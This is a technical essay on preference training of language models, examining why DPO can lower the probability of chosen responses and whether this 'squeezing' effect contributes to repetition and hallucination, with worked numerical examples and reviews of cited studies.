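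Just before the output layer, the model represents the context as a hidden vector $h$. Each token $i$ has an output vector $W_i$, and its logit is the dot product $W_i \cdot h$. The squeezing proof keeps $h$ fixed, whereas Razin and colleagues let both $h$ and the output vectors change. For simplicity, they treat the hidden vector of each context as a free parameter. Differentiating the loss for one pair of single-token responses then gives

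$$\Delta z_i \approx \varepsilon\,\big[\,W_i \cdot (W_+ - W_-) \;+\; \lVert h\rVert^2\,(\mathbb{1}[i=+] - \mathbb{1}[i=-])\,\big]$$

The second term is the fixed-feature result from before. The first term appears because training moves $h$ in the direction $W_+ - W_-$, which raises the logit of any token whose output vector points that way.

In this made-up example with two-dimensional vectors, one step moves $h$ from $(-1, 3)$ to $(0, 4)$ and leaves the output vectors alone.

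| Token | Output vector | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (−1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Never (rejected) | (−2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Yes | (1, 1) | 2 | 4 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

The first coordinate could stand for agreement. "Never" is a stronger denial than "No", so moving away from "Never" also means moving towards "Yes". The gap between the chosen and rejected tokens grew from 2 to 4, as DPO intends, but "Yes" gained the most probability.

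Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token gains less probability, or loses more, when its output vector is more closely aligned with the rejected token's, and when the output vectors of other likely tokens align with the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Output vectors often encode meaning linearly, which could explain why tokens opposite in meaning to the chosen one gained probability in their experiment.

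Their theorem describes what makes the change more negative, but the $\lVert h\rVert^2$ term always pushes the chosen token's probability up. In the example, updating the output vectors with the same step size would make "No" almost certain. The chosen token's probability falls only if the movement of $h$ outweighs this upward push. That is plausible in a real network, where all the layers below the output layer can move $h$.

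One of Ren and Sutherland's two guarantees, that the most likely token gains probability, can also fail when the hidden vector moves. Suppose training starts from the same point, again with fixed output vectors, and only pushes down "Never". One step of size 1 lowers "No", the most likely token, from 0.79 to 0.44 and raises "Yes" from 0.11 to 0.55. The proof therefore doesn't establish that the top token gains in a full language model, so this has to be measured.

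Both accounts fit the same influence decomposition. If $h$ can change, the similarity term $K$ gains a multiple of $WW^\top$, which links tokens with similar output vectors.

### Similarity between longer responses

For responses of several tokens, Razin and colleagues find a further dependence on the hidden vectors along each text. The chosen response falls more when its hidden vectors are similar to the rejected response's. Each pair of positions also has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions. For a chosen token $i$ and a rejected token $y$, working through the output-layer update gives

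$$\alpha = \mathbb{1}[i = y] - p_i^u - p_y^o + \sum_j p_j^u\, p_j^o$$

where $p^o$ is the prediction in the chosen response's context and $p^u$ the prediction in the rejected one's. A positive coefficient, combined with similar hidden vectors, means that pushing down $y$ lowers $i$.

When $i$ and $y$ are different tokens, this coefficient is the bracket from the cross-context squeezing rule with its sign reversed. The similarity account therefore includes the part of squeezing that spreads between contexts. Razin and colleagues report that these coefficients are mostly positive across their models and datasets. Most pairs of positions contain different tokens, so many of the positive coefficients must come from this squeezing condition. However, the sign alone doesn't show how large the effect is.

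They then simplify by setting every coefficient to one, which gives the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h_k^+,\; \sum_{k'} h_{k'}^- \Big\rangle - \Big\lVert \sum_k h_k^+ \Big\rVert^2$$

Here $h_k^+$ and $h_{k'}^-$ are the hidden vectors at each position of the chosen and rejected responses. A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. The simplification drops the token probabilities, which squeezing depends on.

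To test the score, they used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset, then ran DPO separately on subsets of 512 pairs around the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles. On UltraFeedback, subsets with higher scores had larger declines in the probability of chosen responses in all the models, and chosen responses gained probability in the lowest-scoring subsets. This suggests that similarity predicts which pairs make chosen responses lose probability, even without information about how unlikely the rejected tokens are.

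Response length complicates this result. Over 99% of the dot products between hidden vectors are positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so longer rejected responses add more positive terms to the score. High-scoring pairs often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one, and low-scoring pairs often had a shorter one. Under the squeezing account, longer rejected responses should also do more damage, because they involve more downward pushes. Ranking pairs by length alone would be a useful comparison.

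Ren and Sutherland write that the two papers agree on most conclusions and differ mainly on squeezing. They see no contradiction, but say that a full understanding needs a more detailed analysis, which they leave to future work.

### Pairs that differ by one token

Pal et al. (2024) studied chosen and rejected responses that differ in only one token. In Ren and Sutherland's summary of the argument, the text after that token must then become less probable in the chosen response.

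Suppose the chosen response is "Paris is the capital of France" and the rejected one is "Rome is the capital of France". Training pushes "France" up after the first wording and down after the second. If the hidden vectors at the two positions are similar enough that the pushes transfer almost fully, the terms for "France" itself cancel. The remaining change in the logits is

$$\Delta z \approx \varepsilon\,(p^- - p^+)$$

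where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are now the whole predicted distributions after the Paris and Rome wordings. If "France" has a probability of 0.9 after the first and 0.1 after the second, its logit falls by $0.8\varepsilon$. "Italy" rises, because the model expected it after "Rome".

This can lower the chosen response's probability even when the rejected text is not unusual as a whole. But it requires the two responses to share tokens after the point where they differ, so it cannot explain the single-token results. Razin and colleagues also ranked pairs by edit distance, a measure of how many changes turn one text into the other, and found that the ranking did not predict the decline. That is weaker evidence against Pal et al., because even the closest pairs in UltraFeedback may differ by much more than one token.

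### The log-ratio argument

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that the chosen response's probability should fall when SFT on the chosen responses comes before DPO. They start from an identity for the average log-ratio over responses sampled from the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi\big)$$

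The KL divergence is positive whenever the two models differ, so the average must fall as soon as training changes the model. If SFT has made the reference model's outputs resemble the chosen responses, the chosen responses should lose probability too.

The identity is correct, but the last step requires the chosen responses to be distributed exactly like the reference model's own samples. The average log-ratio can also fall while individual responses become more likely. For example, if two responses start at probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and end at 0.9 and 0.1, the average is −0.04, even though the first response gained probability. More SFT on the chosen responses would also move the model away from the reference and lower the average over the reference model's samples, but it would make the chosen responses more likely. The identity holds for any kind of training, so it can't explain why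 DPO in particular lowers the probability of chosen responses.

Rafailov and colleagues support the argument with results from Pythia-2.8B on the TL;DR summaries. When SFT came first, the chosen and rejected responses both lost probability relative to the reference model, but without SFT the chosen responses stayed above their starting level. Squeezing would produce the same contrast, because SFT makes the model's predictions more peaked. Running SFT on other responses to the same prompts would help separate the two explanations, since it could make the predictions equally peaked without training the model on the chosen responses.

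### What changes under Adam

The squeezing proof depends on a token's logit rising in proportion to its probability. Adam rescales gradients, which can also remove this proportionality.

On Adam's first step, nearly every parameter moves by about the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. If we train only the output layer, pushing down one token raises all the other logits by the same amount. In the earlier five-token distribution, suppose such a step lowers E's logit by 1 and raises the others by 1. A's probability rises only from 0.600 to 0.6005, and B, C and D also gain slightly. Plain gradient descent with $\varepsilon = 1$ raised A to 0.693 and lowered B, C and D.

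Later steps are less extreme, because Adam divides each gradient by its typical recent size. A token's logit then rises roughly according to how likely the token is in this context compared with its usual probability. The top-ranked token can still gain a lot if it is rare in other contexts, but it gains less than the proof implies if it is likely almost everywhere. This analysis covers only the output layer, and Adam rescales the updates to the lower layers too. The top-token gains that researchers have measured in language models are therefore better evidence of squeezing in those models than the proof is.

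### Which account fits the evidence?

The accounts differ in when they expect the largest decline and in which tokens they expect to gain.

| Account | Decline is largest when | What gains probability |
|---|---|---|
| Squeezing | Rejected tokens are unlikely and predictions are peaked | Tokens that already rank first |
| Representation similarity | The two responses have similar hidden vectors | Tokens whose output vectors align with chosen minus rejected |
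| One-token difference | The texts are nearly identical | Continuations that fit the rejected wording |
| Log-ratio argument | SFT used the chosen responses | No specific prediction |

An experiment on refusals supports similarity between the chosen and rejected responses over squeezing as the explanation. Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of each model's own responses. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses, and the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, had the same effect.

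When the training responses came from a range of other models instead, the chosen responses gained probability. If unlikely rejected responses were the main cause of the loss, the chosen responses should have lost even more probability with this dataset. But the two datasets differed in other ways, since people had labelled the second one and the responses in each of its pairs were probably more distinct.

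Squeezing better explains why unrelated and scrambled text loses probability during DPO. The CHES score compares only the two responses in a pair, so it doesn't explain why nearly everything else also becomes less likely. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that, outside simple cases, it is hard to tell from their theory what kinds of responses gain probability.

Peaked predictions are weaker evidence, because other kinds of training besides SFT can also make a softmax peaked without any negative gradient. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) analyzes a simplified version of attention, the part of a network that mixes information from different positions. This simplified layer multiplies a trainable matrix by a set of softmax weights. When the weights start out equal and the layer is trained with a standard classification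 loss, gradient descent with very small steps eventually puts all the weight on one position.

Varre and colleagues attribute this to training the weights and the matrix together, not to softmax alone. Their softmax is inside the network, not at the output, so their result doesn't explain why chosen responses lose probability. It does mean that squeezing may not be the only cause of a drop in entropy during DPO.

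Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested whether chosen responses lose probability because of training on their own pair or on other pairs. They used 64 prompts with chosen and rejected responses written by GPT-4o. After one gradient step on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. A light rewording of the chosen response also became more likely, while the probability of an unrelated response to the same prompt hardly changed. After one step on all the pairs together, many of the chosen responses lost probability.

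They call this "semantic spillover" and attribute it to similarities in meaning between responses in different pairs. The contrast suggests that, at the first step, the decline comes mostly from other pairs, in line with Ren's argument that many small downward pushes can outweigh one upward push. But their formula for the batch step adds up the gradients of all the pairs instead of averaging them. If the learning rate was the same, the batch step was also much larger, which might have lowered some responses by itself.

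The experiment doesn't separate squeezing from representation similarity, because either could make training on one pair affect another. Kim and colleagues don't report what happened to the top-ranked tokens. Squeezing would be the better explanation if those tokens gained probability in unrelated contexts after the batch step, and similarity would be if only responses with similar hidden vectors lost probability.

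## Does squeezing cause repetition and hallucination?

Squeezing could make repetition more common, because a model with more peaked predictions gets stuck in loops more easily. The evidence that this happens after ordinary DPO is mostly anecdotal. The link to hallucination is weaker, because Ren and Sutherland's main finding about hallucination comes from SFT, which has no negative gradient.

### From peaked predictions to repeated phrases

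*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) is the usual reference for repetitive output. It studied GPT-2 Large, a model without preference training. With beam search, which looks for high-probability continuations, the model often repeated itself, in one case naming the same Mexican university over and over. Such loops tend to reinforce themselves, because a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs. This held for the vast majority of phrases the paper tested, even random ones.

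Ren and Sutherland argue that DPO pushes a model towards such loops by making its top-ranked tokens more likely. This resembles lowering the sampling temperature, which is the number the logits are divided by before softmax. Temperatures below 1 favour likely tokens, and Holtzman and colleagues found that lowering the temperature makes text less varied and more repetitive.

In the earlier five-token example, one step against E left A, B, C and D with probabilities of about 0.69, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03. Sampling from the original distribution at a temperature of 0.75 would give nearly the same probabilities (0.70, 0.22, 0.06 and 0.02).

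Small increases in token probability matter most where a loop has already started. Suppose a model has just repeated a five-token phrase, and each token of the next repeat has probability $q$. The model completes that repeat with probability $q^5$, and if $q$ stays the same, the expected number of further repeats is $q^5/(1-q^5)$. This is about 0.5 for $q = 0.8$, 3.4 for $q = 0.95$ and 19 for $q = 0.99$.

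The average increase that Ren and Sutherland measured would not be enough by itself to keep a model in a repetition loop. The top token's typical probability rose to about 0.53, and at that level a model would complete a five-token repeat only 4% of the time. Loops must start in contexts where the predictions are much more peaked than average.

There is good evidence that DPO raised top-token probabilities in the small models researchers measured, and that choosing high-probability text leads to repetition. But it is still a conjecture that DPO raises these probabilities enough, in the contexts where loops start, to make repetition more common. The GPT-2 results can't settle this, and they show that models also repeat themselves without any negative gradient.

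Mild squeezing might improve some text. Holtzman and colleagues found that sampling from the full distribution produces incoherent text, because tens of thousands of unlikely tokens together get too much probability. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, keeps only the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. Squeezing also takes probability from unlikely tokens, but it takes some from good alternatives too. If squeezing raises the top token's probability until it reaches the threshold, nucleus sampling picks that token every time.

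### Examples without a rate

Ren and Sutherland show two degenerate outputs from their experiments. One keeps returning to "thank you for using me". The other starts as advice on exercising calf muscles and turns into a string of questions beginning "What if it makes you". Ren and Sutherland say such outputs are less common if SFT also includes the rejected responses. But they give no rates for either version or for the models before DPO, so the examples don't show that DPO made repetition more frequent.

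Their comparison of answer quality has the same gap. They generated answers to 1,000 test questions with each model and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku which were more helpful, but excluded degenerate answers. The number of comparisons was only slightly below 1,000, so such answers were presumably rare.

In the thesis, Ren adds that squeezing moves probability towards high-frequency tokens, which the model can then get stuck on. Strictly, squeezing favours the most likely token in each context, which need not be a common word. But Ren also found that the top token's probability rose both along the chosen response and after scrambled text. This makes it more plausible that predictions stay peaked when a model's own output drifts from its training data.

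### When DPO reduces repetition

Some developers use DPO to prevent repetition. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) reports that training on about 7,000 preference pairs designed to discourage repetition reduced it in models with 7 and 29 billion parameters. In *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025), the rejected responses repeat text 2, 4, 8 or 16 times. DPO reduced all three kinds of repetition that the researchers had seen in their production system.

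In *One Byte, One Token* (2026), 11.9% of 61,600 responses sampled from a 27-billion-parameter model hit the length limit or repeated too much text. DPO on 4,460 pairs cut this to 7.7%, but accuracy on 300 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths questions, fell from 97.7% to 80.7%, and the average output grew from 1,198 to 3,681 tokens.

These results are compatible with squeezing. Inside a loop, the repeated token is usually very likely. If its probability is 0.9, the sum of squared probabilities $S$ is at most 0.82, so the token is a peak, and a small push against it raises the probability of every other token. Holtzman and colleagues mention work from before DPO that pushed down repeated tokens in this way, using an unlikelihood loss. Whether DPO increases or reduces repetition therefore depends partly on what the rejected responses contain.

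A smaller run in *One Byte, One Token*, with 218 pairs and 28 steps, increased repetition. Its preference accuracy was 0.375, which is worse than chance if accuracy here means the share of pairs ranked correctly. The model had probably not learned the preference, so the run is poor evidence of squeezing.

A better test would use ordinary preference pairs and count repetitions before and after DPO in outputs of the same length. *From Loops to Oops* (2024) reports that text becomes steadily more repetitive as it gets longer. In the weaker models, after roughly 150 tokens, about half the tokens had appeared earlier in the output. The paper treats repetition and hallucination as behaviours that models fall back on when uncertain, so the test would also need equally difficult prompts.

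### Tail repetition in Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a family of open-weight models, describes repetition during DPO on general preference data and proposes a different cause. The developers saw "tail repetition" and responses that ended abruptly. They linked both problems to special formatting tokens, including those that mark the end of a message, and excluded these tokens from the DPO loss. They hypothesized that DPO pushes the probability of these tokens both up and down, because they appear in both the chosen and the rejected response.

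An end token follows two different responses, like "France" after the Paris and Rome wordings, so the two pushes on it don't necessarily cancel. Suppose its probability is 0.9 after the chosen response and 0.5 after the rejected one, perhaps because the rejected response breaks off early. If the hidden vectors at the two positions are very similar, the end token's logit falls by about $0.4\varepsilon$ and the model becomes less likely to stop. If the probabilities are swapped, the logit rises by that much and the model may stop too soon.

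The hypothesis can therefore explain both problems even when no rejected token is unlikely. A model that doesn't stop after a complete answer may well start repeating itself, though the report does not test this.

Meta's preference data came mainly from the best models of the previous training rounds, so the rejected responses were probably less unlikely than those in an outside dataset. Tail repetition occurred anyway, which slightly favours the formatting explanation over squeezing. But the report gives no repetition rates with and without the formatting tokens. Meta also added an SFT term with a weight of 0.2 to the DPO loss, which makes it harder to tell what helped.

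### Answers to the wrong question

During SFT, Ren and Sutherland tracked how likely a model was to answer one training question with the chosen answer to another. They never trained the models on these mismatched pairs, but the mismatched answers kept becoming more likely in all five models they plotted, on both datasets. Answers to questions from the test set became more likely at first and then less likely. Rewordings of the correct answer gained less probability than answers to other training questions, although a rewording would have been a much better reply.

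Ren and Sutherland explain this by two upward pushes on probability. For two training questions, A and B, the first push comes from training on A with its own answer, which slightly raises the probability of similar text after A, including B's answer. The second comes from training on B with its own answer, which raises the probability of that answer after B, and some of the increase carries over to A. An answer from the test set gets only the first push, which weakens as the model learns A's answer.

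The influence decomposition shows why the second push helps the mismatched pair. If training changes only the last layer, a small SFT step on token $y$ after question B changes its log-probability after question A by

$$\Delta \log p_y^A \approx \varepsilon c\,\Big(1 - p_y^A - p_y^B + \sum_j p_j^A\, p_j^B\Big)$$

Here $p^A$ and $p^B$ are the predictions after the two questions, each followed by the same part of B's answer, and $c$ is the relative similarity of the two contexts' features. The bracket is never negative, so the mismatched pair gains whenever $c$ is positive. The contexts differ only in the question, so $c$ is probably high.

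A rise in this measure doesn't necessarily mean that the model will answer A with B's answer. Under teacher forcing, the model gets the earlier tokens of B's answer as input at every position. Suppose the answer has 100 tokens, the first token's probability stays at 0.001, and the probability of each of the other 99 rises from 0.20 to 0.26. The answer's log-probability rises by about 26, but the model is no more likely to start it. The finding is better evidence that a model will continue a misplaced phrase than that it will begin one. Searching sampled answers for text from other training answers would test whether the model begins such phrases.

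In the thesis, Ren connects this finding to an example from Ravichander et al. (2025). A user asks for a Python function that uses the scikit-learn library to calculate the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy. The model imports a function called "fscore", which the library does not contain. People use "fscore" as an informal name in online discussions, so the model may have carried it over into code.

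Ren calls this a "hypothetical explanation". The example involves text from pretraining and doesn't show that SFT caused the error. Ren also expects the effect to be stronger when two questions cover similar topics, but the plotted results don't separate similar questions from unrelated ones.

Ren and Sutherland cite Gekhman et al. (2024), *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, as an earlier observation of hallucinations introduced by SFT. Learning new facts is a different cause of error, since a model can reuse an answer for the wrong question even if it already knew everything in that answer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* cites the same work for the principle that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" instead of adding knowledge. Llama 3's developers generated questions from pretraining text and sampled the model's answers. Where the answers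 were consistently informative but wrong, they generated refusals as training data.

Squeezing does not seem to strengthen the wrong-question effect. When Ren and Sutherland ran DPO after SFT, answers to other training questions lost probability along with nearly everything else.

### Strengthening existing errors

Squeezing could also add to hallucination by making a model's most likely answer even more likely, whether or not it is true. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with Sydney at a probability of 0.55, Canberra at 0.40, Melbourne at 0.049 and Perth at 0.001. One training step with $\varepsilon = 1$ against Perth, a false answer, raises Sydney, which is also false, to about 0.60 and lowers Canberra, the correct answer, to 0.37.

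If Canberra had ranked first, the same step would have strengthened the correct answer. Suppose a model faces many questions with these four probabilities, and the correct answer is always one of the top two. The step then improves the accuracy of sampled answers if the top answer is correct for more than about 38% of the questions. If the model always gives its most likely answer, accuracy doesn't change, because the step doesn't reorder the top two. Squeezing can therefore make a model's sampled answers more accurate overall while also making the model repeat its remaining errors more consistently.

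Ren and Sutherland describe this as reinforcing the model's "prior bias". They warn that it could have more serious consequences in methods that train a model on its own outputs over several rounds. The concern is reasonable, but their experiments don't test it or measure whether answers are true.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) points out that when the model wrote both responses in a preference pair and both contain the same hallucination, the comparison can't effectively correct it. If the text before the hallucination is also the same, the push to make the false claim more likely cancels the push to make it less likely. Squeezing from other pairs could still make the claim more likely.

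### Factual errors before and after DPO

The most direct measurements come from Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*. They used GPT-4o-mini to score answers from 0 to 10 for factual reliability and counted any score below 5 as a hallucination. Hallucination rates rose after standard DPO in five of seven models and fell in the other two.

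The researchers also labelled each training response as factual or hallucinated. Where the chosen response was hallucinated and the rejected one was factual, they swapped the two and ran standard DPO again on five of the models.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | After DPO with swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% |
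| LLaMA-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | – |

Some of the increases may be noise. All the rates are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests there were 500 test prompts, so the rise for Qwen2.5-14B would be only four answers. The largest change was the fall for Qwen3-8B.

Swapping the pairs removed all or nearly all of the increase in the four retested models whose rates had risen. Training still pushed one response in each pair up and the other down, so negative gradients alone probably did not cause the rise. Chaduvula and colleagues blame preference data that favours fluent, confident answers over correct ones, and the result supports this explanation. Their dataset included synthetic hallucinations and a rebalanced mix of pairs, so it may have contained more misleading pairs than ordinary preference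 data does.

Squeezing may still have played a part. Swapping changed which responses DPO pushed down, and the new rejected responses may have been more or less likely than the old ones. The study doesn't report token probabilities, so we can't tell whether false answers that ranked first before DPO became more likely.

On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, SFT lowered the score more than DPO did. On the multiple-choice version with one correct answer, Qwen2.5-14B fell from 0.500 to 0.472 after standard DPO and to 0.371 after SFT. SFT on factually correct answers alone still lowered the score to 0.393, and running DPO afterwards raised it to 0.452. Negative gradients can't explain the drop during SFT. The two upward pushes might, but Chaduvula and colleagues suggest instead that SFT teaches the model to give elaborate answers with unnecessary details.

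## Does sampling from the model itself prevent squeezing?

Sampling rejected responses from the model being trained weakens squeezing but does not prevent it. These responses consist mostly of likely tokens, and pushing down a likely token frees a significant amount of probability for several alternatives. But the samples still contain some unlikely tokens, and the samples go out of date as the model changes.

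### Why penalties on a model's own samples cancel

Pushing down a token lets every other token gain if the pushed-down token's probability $p_y$ is at least $S$, the sum of all tokens' squared probabilities. When the model samples the token to push down, the average value of $p_y$ is exactly $S$, because the model picks each token $i$ with probability $p_i$. In the earlier distribution (A 0.60, B 0.25, C 0.10, D 0.049, E 0.001), that average is 0.435. The outside writer in the off-policy example, who preferred C and used E a tenth of the time, would choose tokens to which the model gives an average probability of only 0.22.

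Now suppose training pushes down every token the model samples, good or bad, with the same strength. A push against token $y$ changes the logits by $\varepsilon(p - e_y)$. The average of $e_y$ over the model's own samples is $p$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[\varepsilon\,(p - e_y)\big] = \varepsilon\,(p - p) = 0$$

The table shows how this works for token C. The third column gives the first-order change in C's log-probability per unit of step size, and the last column weights that change by how often the model samples each target.

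| Sampled target | Frequency | Effect on C | Weighted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | +0.265 | +0.159 |
| B | 0.250 | −0.085 | −0.021 |
| C | 0.100 | −1.235 | −0.123 |
| D | 0.049 | −0.286 | −0.014 |
| E | 0.001 | −0.334 | −0.0003 |

Apart from rounding, the last column adds up to zero. C loses probability when the model samples B, D or E, which is the usual squeeze, and loses much more when the model samples C. The model samples A often, and pushing A down raises C's probability enough to offset these losses. If the responses come from an outside writer who rarely uses A, the gains and losses no longer cancel.

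The cancellation is only an average, and it holds only for small steps. A batch of eight responses will not cancel exactly.

### What remains is differences in reward

In practice, training treats good and bad samples differently. Suppose token $i$ earns reward $r_i$ and each push is proportional to the reward, upward if it is positive and downward if it is negative. Averaged over the model's samples, the logits change by

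$$\overline{\Delta z_i} = \varepsilon\, p_i\,(r_i - \bar r), \qquad \bar r = \sum_j p_j r_j$$

Adding the same constant to every reward makes no difference, so only differences in reward matter.

The factor $p_i$ limits how much rare mistakes affect other tokens. If E gets a reward of −1 and all other tokens get 0, C's log-probability falls by about $0.0003\varepsilon$ per sample on average, compared with $0.33\varepsilon$ if every rejected response contained E at that position. Each push against E is as strong as before, but the model samples E only once in a thousand draws. On average, sampling therefore turns a penalty on $\log p_y$ into a much weaker penalty on $p_y$.

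If A is the bad token instead, the log-probabilities of B, C, D and E all rise, by between $0.10\varepsilon$ and $0.25\varepsilon$. This case makes on-policy training attractive, because the model learns to avoid its usual mistake and keeps its alternatives.

But a correct token can still lose probability. Suppose A and D are correct and get a reward of 0, while B, C and E are wrong and get −1. D's log-probability then falls by about $0.06\varepsilon$ on average. The total probability of a correct token rises, as intended, but A's probability rises by slightly more than the total because D's falls. Sampling from the model removes the part of squeezing unrelated to reward, but likely correct answers still have an advantage over unlikely correct ones.

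### What changes in preference pairs

DPO also pushes the chosen response up, so a similar cancellation can occur even with off-policy data. If both responses come from the same source and the labels are random, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average at the first step.

Who wrote a rejected response matters more after the response has made a mistake. Suppose its first sentence makes a false claim, and nothing after that affects the label. DPO still pushes down every later token, in contexts that chosen responses seldom reach. These pushes cancel out on average at the first training step if the model wrote the rest of the response, but if someone else wrote it, they can raise the probability of the model's most likely token, as they did with the outside writer.

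This suggests that the rejected response matters more than the chosen one. Ren and Sutherland mention that self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) may reduce squeezing. SPIN takes the chosen response from a dataset and the rejected one from the model. At its first step, the downward pushes on the rejected responses cancel on average, which leaves an ordinary SFT step on the chosen responses.

### Comparing fresh and old samples

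On-policy preference training often gives better results. Ren and Sutherland cite Tajwar et al. and Guo et al. (both 2024) for this finding. They also cite Guo et al. and Tang et al. (2024) as evidence that a model may fail to learn from the contrast between two responses when both are off-policy.

In the more recent *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on its own responses and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that generated those responses. Online training updates this copy after every step, semi-online training every 5 to 100 steps, and offline training never.

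For maths problems, they paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one. For general instructions, they scored several responses with a reward model and paired the best with the worst. They also tested group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and raises or lowers each one's probability depending on how its reward compares with the group's average.

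The table shows accuracy on Math500, a set of maths problems, and the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares responses to general instructions. The two columns come from separate training runs.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, new copy every 100 steps | 58.9% | – |
| DPO, new copy every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
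| DPO, new copy every 5 steps | – | 78.7% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Offline DPO achieved about half of online DPO's improvement on each benchmark. The starting model generated all of the offline responses, so they were on-policy at the first step. The experiment therefore compares fresh samples with old ones, and doesn't test text from another model or a person. Such text could work even less well, or better if its quality were high enough.

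### Other reasons for the gain

Less squeezing could explain part of the improvement, but benchmark scores don't show what happened to the top-ranked tokens. Online training also provides better chosen responses, because the best of several samples improves as the model does, whereas the offline run keeps learning from the starting model's best attempts. This matters most for general instructions, where quality is a matter of degree. In maths, the chosen answers were correct in both runs, although later ones may have been better reasoned.

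Another reason is coverage. Kim and colleagues prove that the DPO loss does not constrain how a model divides probability among responses outside the dataset. Suppose a chosen response has a probability of 0.3 and a rejected one 0.1. If the model cuts these to 0.03 and 0.01 and gives the freed 0.36 to a third, terrible response, its loss on this pair stays the same.

A fixed dataset may never include the third response, so training may never correct it. With online sampling, the response enters the training data once the model starts producing it often, and the reward model or answer checker can then mark it as bad. By then it has a high probability, so pushing it down returns probability to the alternatives. On-policy sampling can make squeezing less likely and also repair its effects.

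Kim and colleagues also show, in a simplified model of alignment, that more frequent high-quality responses strengthen the gradient and make optimization easier. That benefit doesn't depend on whether the model wrote the responses. To isolate squeezing, an experiment would have to keep the chosen responses the same and compare rejected responses of equal quality but different probability under the model.

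Ren and Sutherland suspect that on-policy methods help for reasons besides reduced squeezing. They didn't track on-policy runs because the training responses change each round, which makes a probe set collected in advance hard to use. This is a problem for probes based on the training pairs, such as rewordings of the rejected response, but unrelated texts, scrambled texts and the top-token sum along a fixed text would still work.

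### How samples go stale

Suppose the model wrote its samples when its distribution was $p^{\text{old}}$ and training has since changed it to $p$. If training pushes all of these samples down equally, the average change in the logits is

$$\varepsilon\,(p - p^{\text{old}})$$

Tokens that have gained probability since the model generated the samples gain more, and tokens that have lost probability lose more. For example, after the earlier push against E, a round of equal penalties on the old samples would raise A's logit by $0.09\varepsilon$ on average and lower the logits of the other four. An initial squeeze can therefore reinforce itself until the model generates new samples.

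Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning method GRPO builds on, corrects for this by multiplying each push by the token's current probability divided by its probability at sampling time. With this ratio, the pushes again average to zero over old samples. PPO also stops pushing a penalized token down once the ratio falls below a set limit, such as 0.8. DPO has neither this correction nor this limit.

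Ren and Sutherland write that PPO automatically avoids large negative gradients on unlikely tokens. This is true of a token that has become much less likely since the model sampled it. But if a token was already unlikely when sampled, the ratio of its current probability to its probability at sampling still starts at 1, so PPO applies the full negative gradient.

Moderately old samples may do little harm in practice. In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues on maths, updating the copy that generates the samples every 100 steps worked about as well as updating it every step, even though their DPO runs had no ratio to correct for the delay. How long samples stay useful must depend on how far each step moves the model, so an interval of 100 steps may not work as well at a higher learning rate.

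### Unlikely tokens in fresh samples

Even a response sampled from the current model contains tokens that can cause squeezing. In the five-token distribution, only A has a probability above $S$, so the model picks a token with probability below $S$ 40% of the time. Over 100 such positions, it would have about a 10% chance of picking E at least once, and a long chain of reasoning can contain thousands of tokens.

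These tokens do no lasting harm on average if good and bad samples contain them equally often. But GRPO can penalize wrong answers most strongly when they are rare, because it divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If four of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If seven are correct, each correct answer gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. A rare wrong answer may well contain an unlikely step, and the strongest penalty would then fall where squeezing is worst.

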